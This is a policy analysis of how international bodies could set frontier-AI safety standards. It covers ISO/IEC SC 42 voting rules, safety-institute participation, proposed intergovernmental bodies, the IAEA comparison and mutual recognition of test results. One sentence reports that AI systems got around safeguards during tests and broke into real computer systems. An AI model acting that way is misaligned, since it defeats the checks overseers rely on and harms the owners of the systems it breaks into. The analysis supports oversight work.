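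She rates legitimacy High because ISO has published more than 24,500 standards across many industries, and because countries such as Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia take an active part in SC 42. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules add a reason she does not give, since they favour international standards over domestic ones. ISO and IEC wrote their common rulebook, the Directives, to meet the WTO's six principles for such standards, which include openness, consensus and attention to developing countries (ISO/IEC, 2026). A government that departs from an SC 42 standard may have to justify itself to its trading partners, but it can ignore the Network's guidance without explanation.

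Responsiveness is Low because SC 42 works slowly and typically revises a standard only every five years, and expertise is Low because its members are generalists. Fort also points out that ISO and IEC take up only what their members propose and approve. SC 42 will therefore not start on a test for dangerous capabilities until someone proposes one and enough countries agree.

### Members and output

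A participating member has one vote and must use it on every formal question and contribute to meetings. An observing member receives the documents and may comment and attend meetings, but cannot vote on the committee's ordinary business.

SC 42 has grown quickly. The table compares Fort's figures with those from ISO's page for the committee in December 2020, the committee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) and ISO's catalogue in June 2026. The catalogue does not cover membership.

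| | December 2020 | August 2024 (Fort) | September 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members | 31 | 39 | 49 | – |
| Observing members | 16 | 26 | 26 | – |
| Published documents | 6 | 31 | 40 | 43 |
| Documents in development | 22 | 35 | 61 | 49 |

The last row is the least reliable. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) counted 44 active projects only a month after Fort counted 35, probably because the committee includes early work that the public catalogue leaves out. The fall from 61 to 49 may have the same cause.

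No title in the catalogue mentions frontier AI or dangerous capabilities, but several projects bear on them. In June 2026 they stood as follows:

- ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, on red-teaming: early drafting
- ISO/IEC 25870, on what an AI incident report should contain: early drafting
- ISO/IEC TS 25568, on addressing risks in generative AI: out to the members as a committee draft
- ISO/IEC 24970, on the logs an AI system should keep: at the final approval stage
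- ISO/IEC 42105, on human oversight of AI systems: at the final approval stage

The committee's longer-term plans are cautious. In 2025 its working group on computational methods put a "potential AGI related topic" (artificial general intelligence) five or more years away. That group works mostly on performance and efficiency, so its plan is weak evidence about safety. The testing group's plan is more worrying, because it also puts a specification for testing systems that keep learning five or more years away.

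### From proposal to publication

ISO (2026) told its members in May that a single edition of the Directives, which set out the procedure, would apply from 5 October 2026. This edition replaces the previous one and the separate supplement for JTC 1, the joint committee on information technology to which SC 42 belongs.

| Stage | What happens | Who acts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | A group explores an idea | An existing working group or ad hoc group | Cancelled after 24 months without a proposal |
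| Proposal | Members decide whether to start | Participating members vote | 12 weeks, or as few as 8 |
| Preparatory | Experts write a working draft | A working group | No fixed length |
| Committee | National bodies comment, and the committee tries to settle substantial objections | National bodies | No fixed length |
| Enquiry | Ballot on the full draft | Any national body may vote | Usually 12 weeks |
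| Approval | Ballot on the final draft | Any national body may vote | Usually 8 weeks |
| Maintenance | The committee confirms, revises, amends or withdraws the document | SC 42 | By a date set for each document, from May 2027 |

Under the edition in force until October, a national body, the committee's secretariat or certain outside organisations could propose a project. In a committee of SC 42's size, at least five participating members had to commit to working on it. Neither rule is among the twenty main changes ISO lists for the new edition.

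Under the new, stricter time limit, a project has to reach approval within 36 months. A full International Standard or an amendment to one can get a single extension of up to 12 months, after which ISO automatically cancels the project if it is still unapproved. A group that used the full 24 months of the preliminary stage, the 36 months and the longest extension would take six years.

ISO/IEC 42001 was quicker than that. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42 approved the project plan in October 2020, and the standard was published in December 2023. ChatGPT was released in between. A management standard can stay useful after such an unexpected change far more easily than a list of test questions can.

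### Counting a ballot

According to the Japanese Standards Association (JSA), at both the enquiry and approval stages an International Standard needs the support of at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against it. Abstentions do not count.

Suppose 13 of SC 42's 49 participating members abstain and no other country votes. Of the remaining 36 votes, at least two-thirds (24) must be for the draft and no more than a quarter (9) against it. A draft with 26 votes for and 10 against meets the first requirement but fails the second. Ten countries can therefore block the text, and its supporters need 27 votes.

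#### What allies and rivals can do

Ten of the eleven Seoul signatories are countries with their own vote (the European Union has none). In a ballot with 36 votes, they could block a text on their own, but only if all ten opposed it, and they would need 17 other countries to pass one. If all 49 participating members voted, blocking a text would take 13 votes, three more than the ten have.

China and the United States each have one vote, like every other country, and each would need nine partners to block a text in the smaller ballot. In two-party talks either can veto anything, so both governments would lose some control if a subject moved to SC 42, and neither could hold up a standard that most other countries want.

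Abstentions make blocking easier. Under the Directives, a national body should consider abstaining if it has no experts on the subject or cannot reach agreement at home. Many countries are in that position on frontier AI. If 21 of the 49 abstained, only 28 votes would remain, and eight votes against would be enough to block.

Any national body may vote at these two stages, so countries outside the committee can also decide the result, although their votes count only in the second test. If the participating members split 24 to 12 in favour and 12 outside countries also vote in favour, the draft passes. Exactly two-thirds of the participating members support it, and exactly a quarter of all 48 votes are against it. Without the outside countries, a third of the votes would have been against the draft, and it would have failed.

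The reverse can happen too. If participating members back a text by 32 to 4 but nine of the 12 outsiders oppose it, 13 of the 48 votes, or 27%, are negative and the text fails. A government that wanted to stop a standard could therefore seek votes from countries that took no part in drafting it.

ISO and IEC prohibit proxy voting, so the leader of a bloc cannot cast its allies' votes. Open disputes also seem to be uncommon. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records that the committee passed 34 resolutions at its October 2024 meeting, unanimously except where noted. But the first concerned setting up a joint working group, and countries agree on such matters more easily than on how much risk to tolerate.

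#### Two exceptions

A Technical Specification, the form SC 42 has chosen for red-teaming, needs less support to pass. Under the previous edition of the Directives, it passed if two-thirds of the participating members that voted were in favour, so blocking a text in a 36-vote ballot took 13 votes against.

ISO is also changing how it approves projects shared by two committees. It found that the approval criteria reflected only the members of the committee in charge and could under-represent the other committee's members, so it is moving to a joint vote. This could affect the standards on testing AI that SC 42 writes with SC 7, the software engineering committee. Anyone counting votes on those standards would first need to check which committee's members are included.

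### How a safety institute gets a say

An institute has no vote in SC 42, so it has to work through people who do. The route has four steps:

1. It joins the national committee that prepares its country's comments and votes. In the United States an industry-based committee called INCITS runs this group for JTC 1, according to ANSI's *U.S. Participation in ISO Activities* (2025). In India the committee is LITD 30, part of the Bureau of Indian Standards.
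2. It asks the national body to appoint one of its scientists to the working group. Only registered experts may take part, but the group's convenor can invite a guest to up to two meetings, which is a cheap way to find out whether the work is worth the time.
3. The scientist helps to write the draft, formally in a personal capacity and not as the country's representative. This is the best moment to change the text, because the group works by consensus and has no national votes to count.
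4. When the draft goes to the members, the institute returns to its national committee to argue for particular comments and for a yes or no.

The closest real example is in the United States, where NIST is editing the incident-reporting project and plans a draft on testing. This work covers most of the route, though neither text has reached a final ballot. An institute without a parent agency experienced in standards work would find the first two steps harder.

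#### The liaison route

Organisations that are not countries can apply for liaison status, which does not give them a vote. Those in category A may appoint experts to working groups, and those in category C take part only in particular working groups. ISO lists three organisations in category C and 26 in category A, including the OECD, Consumers International and MLCommons, which builds shared AI tests.

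The European Commission is in category A, so scientists from its AI Office could join a working group without a member state appointing them, even though the EU is not a member of SC 42. They would still have to rely on the member states' national bodies for votes.

The list includes neither the Network nor any safety institute. If the Network applied, its ten members could put forward experts together, which would suit the smaller institutes that cannot spare someone for every project. The Network might have to create a legal entity first, since ISO has normally required one.

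Liaison status would also let the Network propose texts through the new Directives' adoption process. This process replaces JTC 1's older fast-track routes. The Network could then offer SC 42 its finished guidance on automated tests instead of asking a working group to start from nothing.

### Who actually takes part

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 reports that more than a third of its member countries are developing countries. The committee counts over 800 experts, and about 250 people attend each plenary meeting, half of them remotely. It does not break down the expert or attendance figures by country, so the list of people who run the committee is the best public evidence of who does the work.

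ISO/IEC JTC 1 listed 17 such posts in November 2024. Experts from the United States and Japan held three each, those from Ireland and Britain two each, and those from Australia, Canada, China, France, Italy, South Africa and Switzerland one each. No one from Latin America held a post, and only the Chinese and South African posts went to people from outside the rich countries. The South African represented ISO's committee on language, which shares a working group with SC 42.

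Holding a post as chair or convenor matters less than having a vote, because chairs and convenors are supposed to set aside their national positions. But convenors run the meetings where experts settle the text, and people who hold these posts for years know the procedure better than newcomers.

A country can gain drafting work by supplying experts, as India has. An Indian expert edited SC 42's standard on managing big data analytics, and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) backed another to edit a project on removing personal details from training data. SC 42 has held nine plenaries in person, one in Delhi and the rest in China, Japan, South Korea, the United States and Europe, so African and Latin American delegates have always had to fly to another continent or join by video.

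#### The cost of staying a member

National bodies are formally equal, but each has to pay for travel and its experts' time. A participating member that misses a required ballot, or that skips two meetings in a row and has no experts in the working groups, gets a reminder. If it does not respond satisfactorily within four weeks, it becomes an observer and has to wait 12 months before it can ask to return. Remote attendance and abstentions both count as participation, so a poor country can keep its seat at little expense, though doing only that gives it little influence over the text.

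ISO's twinning scheme pairs an experienced national body with one from a developing country. With the new Directives, ISO moved the policy into separate guidance. Twinning would be easy to apply to frontier AI. A country with a safety institute could share its working-group expert with its twin and pay for the twin's own scientist to attend.

The next choice of chair is another opportunity. The current chair, Wael Diab, is an American whose term runs until the end of 2027. ANSI, the American standards body, runs the secretariat and will nominate a successor, who then needs approval from two-thirds of the JTC 1 participating members that vote. The new rules encourage secretariats to consider candidates from other countries. The chair has no vote, but choosing one from India or Brazil would weaken the complaint that Americans run the committee.

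Helping countries attend meetings solves only part of the problem. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed how well prepared 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Most were relatively strong on institutions but weaker on technical safety and evaluation. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Individual scores might be disputed, because the study relied on public information and was published by the World Internet Conference, which is based in Beijing. But the broad finding is plausible, and it implies that many delegates would vote on test methods that nobody in their country has used.

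### Speed, price and expertise

ISO and IEC have several kinds of document that are faster to produce than an International Standard. Besides Technical Specifications, a committee can issue a Publicly Available Specification, which under the previous rules needed only a simple majority of the participating members voting. An International Workshop Agreement comes from an open workshop outside the committees. These documents suit methods that people want to try before committing to them, but they reflect less agreement, so governments have less reason to cite them in law.

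None of them would keep up with the tests themselves. Even an amendment is slow. In April 2024, SC 42 set October 2026 as the target for publishing one. Fort is right to rate responsiveness Low for anything that depends on the latest models.

Her point about revision is weakening. From May 2027 ISO will replace its regular reviews with "stability dates", and each committee will have to decide by those dates whether its documents are still valid. SC 42 could choose a short period for a text on red-teaming and a long one for vocabulary. Whether it does depends on whether its members have the staff to monitor dozens of documents at once.

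The price of standards is an easier problem to fix. A fee that is negligible for a developer can keep a student or a small charity from reading them. In April 2023, SC 42 supported a request to make its vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, free of charge. Governments could ask for every document on frontier safety to be free and offer to replace the lost income. This would cost little compared with what they already spend on their safety institutes.

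Fort's Low rating for expertise fits the national bodies better than the working groups that draft the standards. Working groups consist of individually appointed experts, and a country may appoint someone who tests frontier models professionally. But if the safety institutes stay away, most of those testers will come from the developers, and the national bodies that vote on the standard will have few people who can tell a strict test from a lenient one.

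## Creating a new intergovernmental body

Governments have no seats of their own in SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI standards, so a minister who wants a stricter test has to persuade a national standards body, which may have other priorities. In an intergovernmental body, governments are the members and are accountable for the standards it sets. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) already works this way, and one of its study groups is working on AI benchmarks, but several governments and scholars want a new body.

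| | Members | Role in standards | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution suggested by Finland and Norway | UN member states, if they create it | Set standards and enable verification | An idea to explore |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN members | Discussion only | One session held, the next due in May 2027 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | At least 34 signatories, open to all countries | Harmonise technical standards | Founding agreement signed |
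| Belfield's International AI Agency | States, attracted by access to chips | Write safeguards and monitor compliance | Academic proposal |

### The call from Finland and Norway

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a short statement with twenty other signatories. The text, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

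- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

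The leaders asked the wrong people for mandatory testing. A company can test its own models but cannot require competitors to test theirs. Only governments can make testing mandatory, and the signatories did not promise to do so.

They also left open who would belong to the institution, how it would vote and who would pay for it. Stubb was firmer in the press release *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), where he encouraged UN members to act to create such bodies.

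Convening states is the least intrusive of the three powers, because a meeting does not bind anyone to act. But the power needs a trigger that governments cannot dispute for months, which is difficult while developers measure dangerous abilities against different baselines. One workable rule would require a meeting within a week whenever two members' safety institutes report that a model has reached an agreed score on the same test. This rule would cover only models that the institutes can access.

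#### How many countries signed

Press reports differ on how many countries joined the call. *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (Pajhwok Afghan News, 2026) gives 20 countries and the European Union, while *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries and the European Commission. The Finnish press release mentions 22 leaders from 20 countries.

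The Finnish list has 22 names, including Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and both the president and prime minister of Finland, so it covers 20 countries plus the Commission. The figure of 21 probably counts Finland twice, although another country could have joined overnight because the statement remained open for endorsement.

The signatories include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among those that did not sign. Only half of the Network's ten members signed (Australia, Canada, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore). Five of the six states on the Prime Minister of Canada's list for the Paris Call had already signed this text, so largely the same governments supported both.

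None of the leading frontier developers is headquartered in a signatory country, but they sell their products in those countries. The Commission's signature therefore matters most, because the Commission enforces the AI Act across a market that developers would find expensive to leave.

### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025, and it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 members had a seat. Of these, 170 took part, according to *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), an article which Finlay wrote with Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora.

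During the preparations, governments, companies, researchers and civil society sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack computing power and skilled people. Most other groups ranked safety first. A body run by governments would therefore probably spend much of its time and money on access to AI, unless its founders protected a budget for safety work.

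The dialogue cannot bind anyone, and its mandate currently covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. A UN scientific panel of 40 experts, which has a three-year mandate, supplies it with evidence. The panel's chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise its findings. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want a formal channel from the panel to the negotiators, who now work separately from it.

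#### What the dialogue could produce

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the "Dialogue of Dialogues", a plan that came out of Geneva. The plan would link existing initiatives and let smaller coalitions move ahead, without creating a world regulator. Costa Rica suggested aiming for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House thinks countries could achieve this with shared terminology, comparable risk classes, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and evaluation methods that work in many languages.

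Most of that list is realistic, because it overlaps with subjects that SC 42 and the Network have already started on. For the same reason, a UN process would add little by rewriting these texts from scratch, but it could lead governments that have followed neither group to adopt them.

Finlay and Bogantes Zamora similarly propose a common reference baseline for safety, built from existing texts, including the OECD's AI principles, the companies' Seoul commitments, and ISO and NIST standards. A country with no AI law could use it to see what others already expect. It would contain few tests for dangerous abilities, though, since most of these texts set out principles or management procedures. They also want a trust fund, like the one that supports the UN's climate science panel, to pay for poorer countries' participation.

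On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The dialogue is due to meet only once in that period. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for the framework. Governments could plausibly agree on a list of principles and a reporting form in a year, but an inspectorate would take much longer, even if the largest powers wanted one.

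### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has gone further than the UN by founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Guterres attended the ceremony.

Besides China, the founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as many African and Asian countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Asian members include Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Pakistan. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, which brings the total to at least 34.

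Under the agreement, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. It is to follow the purposes of the UN Charter and promote AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua's summary mentions no voting rule and no power to bind members. Any country may join, and one aim is to help developing countries catch up in AI, according to the chair's statement from the conference where China presented WAICO, as quoted by BRICS Africa Channel.

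The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has a role in standards, though its extent is unclear. RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions, along with making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. Harmonising usually means making existing national standards agree, which requires less expertise than writing a new test for frontier models. In 2025 the Chinese diplomat Ma Zhaoxu said WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

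WAICO could have influence even if its texts stay voluntary, because many members lack a safety institute and could adopt whatever test method it recommends. If that method came from CAICT, the Chinese academy that already tests models, Chinese practice would become the default in several dozen countries. Fort hopes the allied institutes' practices will spread in the same way.

Countries can join more than one group. Kazakhstan is a founding member of WAICO, signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, and in June joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. Such a country would not have to choose between standards if its groups accepted the same one.

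### Why Washington refuses and Beijing wants the UN

At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the United States was the only country to oppose the UN's plans.

The administration's AI Action Plan argues that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that China's influence over them is growing. Kratsios also called the concern with existential risk an "ideological fixation". The government would rather have American practices become standard through exports of American AI.

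The United States objects to a central authority more than to meeting other governments. It sent a White House adviser to the Geneva dialogue, and thirty-four other countries signed its joint statement on AI opportunity at the Pax Silica summit. In September 2026 the G20's innovation ministers, including China's, agreed on a statement that covered standards, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). The United States would therefore be more likely to take part in a new body if it issued voluntary texts and had no power over companies.

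American policy has also changed before. The United States endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, both during Trump's first term. The founders of a new body could allow for another change by letting the United States join later on the same terms as other members.

At the same Security Council debate, Ma Zhaoxu criticised "unilateralism and protectionism" and called for norms and standards based on international consensus. China also argued that every nation needed a seat, to stop AI governance from becoming "a game of the club of wealthy nations". Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 treats the UN as the main place for this work.

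CSIS thinks China sees the UN as a way to weaken American leadership and gain goodwill. That is probably part of the motive, but the argument for giving every country a seat is sound whoever makes it. China's conduct is a better reason to doubt its commitment to the UN. It founded WAICO outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026) and put the headquarters in Shanghai. It also did not sign the call from Finland and Norway, although that call is for action by UN members.

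### Belfield's International AI Agency

Belfield gives the most detailed plan for a body with real powers. His agency is one of four institutions that depend on one another.

Each government would first pass domestic laws requiring developers to report any training run above a set amount of computation, protect it from theft, and share test results before release. The agency would then harmonise these national rules and check that countries applied them. A Secure Chips Agreement would support these rules by allowing only countries with a certified system of regulation to import the most advanced AI chips. The United States and its allies would also train frontier models together in a public-private partnership.

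The agency would grow in five phases:

1. Safety institutes test the next generation of frontier models.
2. Their network builds ways to share data and test together.
3. Governments use the AI summits to agree on safeguards, such as risk thresholds and levels of protection against theft.
4. The agency begins monitoring, at first by comparing what companies publish with what they promised.
5. Auditors visit data centres to check that nobody has tampered with the monitoring features on the chips.

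By December 2026 the institutes had done much of what the first two phases require, but the third had not progressed beyond promises. For the fourth, Belfield suggests a remote check in which an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects secrets but, like a count of chips, cannot distinguish training from serving customers.

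Belfield's plan is for an agency to harmonise domestic laws, but the United States, which would be its most important member, now lacks such a law. Belfield wrote in September 2024, when he expected rules on reporting training runs to become stricter. Tanner and colleagues report that the executive order of June 2026 instead set up voluntary access to models for up to 30 days before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

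The fourth institution would also make the second harder to create, because China would have to accept an agency's inspectors while its rivals pooled their resources to build stronger models than its own. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase of the partnership, when those adversaries may have little reason to agree.

He compares his agency with an International AI Organisation that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023. Theirs would certify whole jurisdictions, as aviation and shipping bodies do, while his would monitor individual companies and data centres. Certifying a jurisdiction is less intrusive, so rivals would probably accept it sooner. The drawback, as the FATF found, is that jurisdictions can pass laws that change little in practice.

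### How far the atomic energy comparison holds

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has included both the United States and Russia (originally as the Soviet Union) since it was founded in 1957. Belfield counts 178 of the UN's 193 member states (92%) as IAEA members. Anyone who wants an AI body that includes rival states has good reason to study how the IAEA attracted them.

#### What drew countries in

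IAEA members get benefits in return for joining, a feature that carries over well to AI. Under its statute, the IAEA is meant to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, as well as to guard against military use. Even a country with no reactor can get help with radiotherapy. An AI agency could offer computing power, training and trusted evaluations, which is close to what governments asked for before the Geneva dialogue.

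The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and the agency extended them over decades. An AI body could likewise start small, with incident reports.

The United States and the Soviet Union could support strict IAEA inspections partly because they gave up very little themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept full safeguards but exempts the five recognised nuclear powers, so inspectors mostly worked in other countries. Most of the risk from frontier AI originates in the United States and China. An international AI body that exempted both countries would have little to inspect, but including them would mean asking more of them than the IAEA ever has.

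Both governments want to keep terrorists and criminals from using AI to build weapons, a shared interest that resembles non-proliferation. Neither would lose an advantage over the other under a standard for safeguards against such misuse, so the comparison is more useful for such safeguards than for limits on training.

The IAEA's safeguards are binding while its safety standards are mostly voluntary, a difference that people who cite the agency often overlook. Countries sign agreements that bind them to the safeguards, which check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Governments decide for themselves whether to put the safety standards for running a reactor into law. An AI body could issue standards on the same basis without any inspectors.

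#### What has no match in AI

One of three common criticisms of the comparison that Belfield answers is that governments do not agree on the danger as they did in 1957. He replies that evaluations will supply the evidence. More evidence has appeared since, and the signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian call cite AI systems that got around safeguards during tests and broke into real computer systems. But the American government still does not support global oversight, so evidence alone may not be enough.

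Critics also object that software is intangible, unlike uranium. Belfield accepts this for a finished model but not for training, which needs huge and expensive sites. He estimates that by 2030 a frontier training run could need five gigawatts of power. The AI chip supply chain is also narrower than the nuclear one. Each controlled nuclear item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

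This is a good argument for controlling chips but a weaker one for controlling models, because people can copy a trained model. Belfield concedes that his plans would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training across many sites, made large data centres less important.

Belfield responds to the claim that the IAEA has failed by saying that most assessments find it remarkably successful. Even so, its pace would be too slow for AI. Belfield cites a forecast that the largest training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 did. Counting from GPT-4's release in 2023, that means growing about 3.7 times a year (10,000^(1/7)). At that rate, if a treaty body took three years to revise a limit on training, the largest run would have grown about fiftyfold.

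### Votes for countries of very unequal weight

If each of 193 member states had one vote, the United States and China would have only two votes between them, and neither would accept that in a body that could constrain its own developers. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, which draws heavily on conversations with language models, lists weighted voting and permanent seats among the alternatives. The International Monetary Fund, for example, gives larger contributors more votes.

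If a body weighted votes by computing power, the UN panel's rough shares for the largest AI supercomputers would give the United States 75% of the votes, China 15% and all other countries 10%. Under a two-thirds rule, the United States could pass any text alone. China could block a text only if the rule required more than 85% of the votes, which is the combined share of the United States and the other countries. If the threshold were above 85% but below 90%, the United States and China could each block a text, but the other countries could not, even together.

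A second condition could protect the other member countries. A text might need support from countries with more than 85% of computing power and also from two-thirds of member countries, which is 129 if all 193 join. Any text adopted this way would be widely acceptable, but few would pass. The rule would suit a definition of a serious incident, but it would be unworkable for a test that needs revising every few months.

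### What a body can do with a major power missing

The same shares give a rough idea of how much of that computing power a body could cover. WAICO includes China but not the United States, so its members hold at most 25%. The signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian call include neither country and hold at most 10%. A body that included the United States but not China could cover up to 85%.

| Subject | Without the United States | Without China |
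|---|---|---|
| Definitions, risk classes, incident forms | Usable | Usable |
| Tests of open-weight models in many languages | Usable | Usable, including on Chinese models |
| Tests before release | Only where members make them a condition of sale | American models if Washington agrees; Chinese ones if members make tests a condition of sale |
| Incident warnings between governments | Misses many that begin in American laboratories | Misses many that begin in Chinese laboratories |
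| Limits on training | Leaves out most frontier training | Leaves out the main rival, so American developers would object |

Chatham House similarly judges that the UN process cannot constrain the United States or China but can help other countries' rules work together. The signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian call could still reach American developers if the European Union made an agreed test a condition of sale. Like any rule on sales, this would not cover models used only internally.

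A new organisation is hard to justify if it would only write definitions and forms, because SC 42 already writes such texts and any country can join it. Governments can add commitments that only they can make, such as warning each other of incidents, accepting test results from each other's laboratories, or paying for evaluators in countries that have none. The signatories of the September call could start by making these commitments to each other, and leave limits on training until both the United States and China are willing to discuss them.

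## Carrying one standard through several groups

Fort concludes that her three models (SC 42, an alliance and a new treaty body) are "not mutually exclusive". She proposes a multi-track system in which each group writes the standards it is best suited to, and the safety institutes take part in every group to keep the standards consistent.

### What the arrangement assumes

Fort does not explain how the institutes would keep the texts consistent. The institutes would have to be present in every group, have staff to spare and agree with each other, and none of this is certain.

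The American institute comes closest to taking part in all the groups. It belongs to the Network, its parent agency NIST edits SC 42's project on incident reports, and it could prepare texts for the talks with China, although the Treasury leads those. Fort wrote her plan before China founded WAICO, so it includes no link to that body, which may recommend test methods to dozens of countries.

Staff time is a tighter limit. Following four groups, at half of a specialist's time each, would take two full-time people. That is about a sixth of the American institute's staff in 2024, and it doesn't include any time for testing.

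Agreement will depend on the subject. The American institute's remit includes opposing burdensome foreign regulation, while the EU's AI Office enforces a regulation. The two could probably agree on how to classify an incident, but would find it harder to agree on what a company must do afterwards. An institute's job can also change. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises an April meeting where officials and experts gave the example of an institute moving from studying future risks to enforcing rules. Companies may speak less freely to an institute's scientists if those scientists could later inspect them.

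### Routes from one group to another

Fort suggests that the allies could later submit their standards to SC 42. Until October 2026 its parent committee, JTC 1, had two special routes for finished texts. Under the fast-track procedure, a participating country or a category A liaison organisation could submit an existing standard directly to a ballot of national bodies. Under the route for publicly available specifications, an outside consortium could submit its specifications to a similar ballot once it had convinced JTC 1 that the consortium's procedures were sound. This second route led to a full International Standard, not to the lesser ISO document also called a Publicly Available Specification.

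The OpenDocument file format shows how quick this could be. The industry consortium OASIS approved it in May 2005, and ISO and IEC published it as a standard in November 2006. Under the single adoption process that has replaced these routes, a group of institutes can still either finish a text alone and ask for a yes or no, or share drafts through a liaison and let the committee influence them. Sharing drafts takes longer but reveals objections while they are still easy to address.

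A standard can also enter national law without passing through ISO, since a government can cite any text. Lawyers then have to decide whether to cite a particular edition or whichever is current. Citing a particular edition gives companies certainty, but the law falls behind each time the standard's drafters revise it. Citing the current edition avoids this but lets a body outside the legislature change what companies must do. For tests that change every few months, a law could state the duty and let a regulator specify which edition applies.

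### Mutual recognition of test results

Under mutual recognition, one jurisdiction accepts test results or certificates issued in another. A developer could then have a model tested in Singapore and use the result in Canada. Ten jurisdictions would need 45 agreements to cover every pair (10 × 9 / 2), so one arrangement that they all sign is far easier to maintain.

To accept another country's test results, a country has to trust the laboratory and know exactly what it tested, even when both countries use the same test method. Participants in Tanner and colleagues' meeting named common taxonomies, benchmarks and conformity-assessment procedures as the building blocks. Singapore already has part of this. It matches companies with outside testers in a trial programme, and demand was strong enough that it added an accreditation scheme for the testers.

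OpenAI says a report on a frontier test should disclose the system tested, the tools it could use, how testers drew out its abilities, what resources they had, and how they checked the results. A foreign regulator would need all of this because, for example, a model may fail a hacking task without tools but complete it with them. The regulator would also need the exact model version and a rule for when an update invalidates the old result.

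### A precedent from computer security

Governments have already carried a security standard from a small group to a global body. In the early 1990s the United States, Canada and four European countries had separate criteria for judging whether a computer product was secure, so a company might need several evaluations of the same product. In 1993 government agencies from the six countries, including NIST, began merging these criteria into a single standard, the Common Criteria.

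ISO and IEC had started work on the same subject in 1990 and made slow progress. The six governments sent drafts to their working group rather than compete with them. The governments completed a first version in January 1996, tried it out in real evaluations, and revised it in 1998. ISO and IEC published the result as ISO/IEC 15408 in December 1999, six years after the merger began.

Five of the six countries signed a separate arrangement in October 1998 to accept each other's certificates, and about thirty countries eventually joined, including India and Malaysia. China adopted the standard as a national one in 2001 but did not join the arrangement. A rival state can therefore use a standard without other countries having to trust its laboratories.

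The arrangement's members at first recognised certificates up to the fourth of seven levels of assurance. In 2014 they lowered the limit to the second level, except for products evaluated against jointly written requirements, partly because results at higher levels were hard to compare. Vendors also complained that evaluation was slow and expensive, and that a certificate might cover an old version by the time it arrived. Both problems would be worse for AI models, which developers update more often and which nobody yet knows how to test as thoroughly.

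The nearest precedent in AI moved faster but produced a weaker result. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the White House obtained voluntary commitments from developers, which became the basis for a G7 code of conduct in late 2023. In 2024 the OECD completed a framework for companies to report on how they follow the code, and 49 governments outside the G7 joined a group supporting it. The text spread widely within about a year, but a laboratory cannot check a company's account of its own conduct against a standard.

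### A worked example: grading AI incidents

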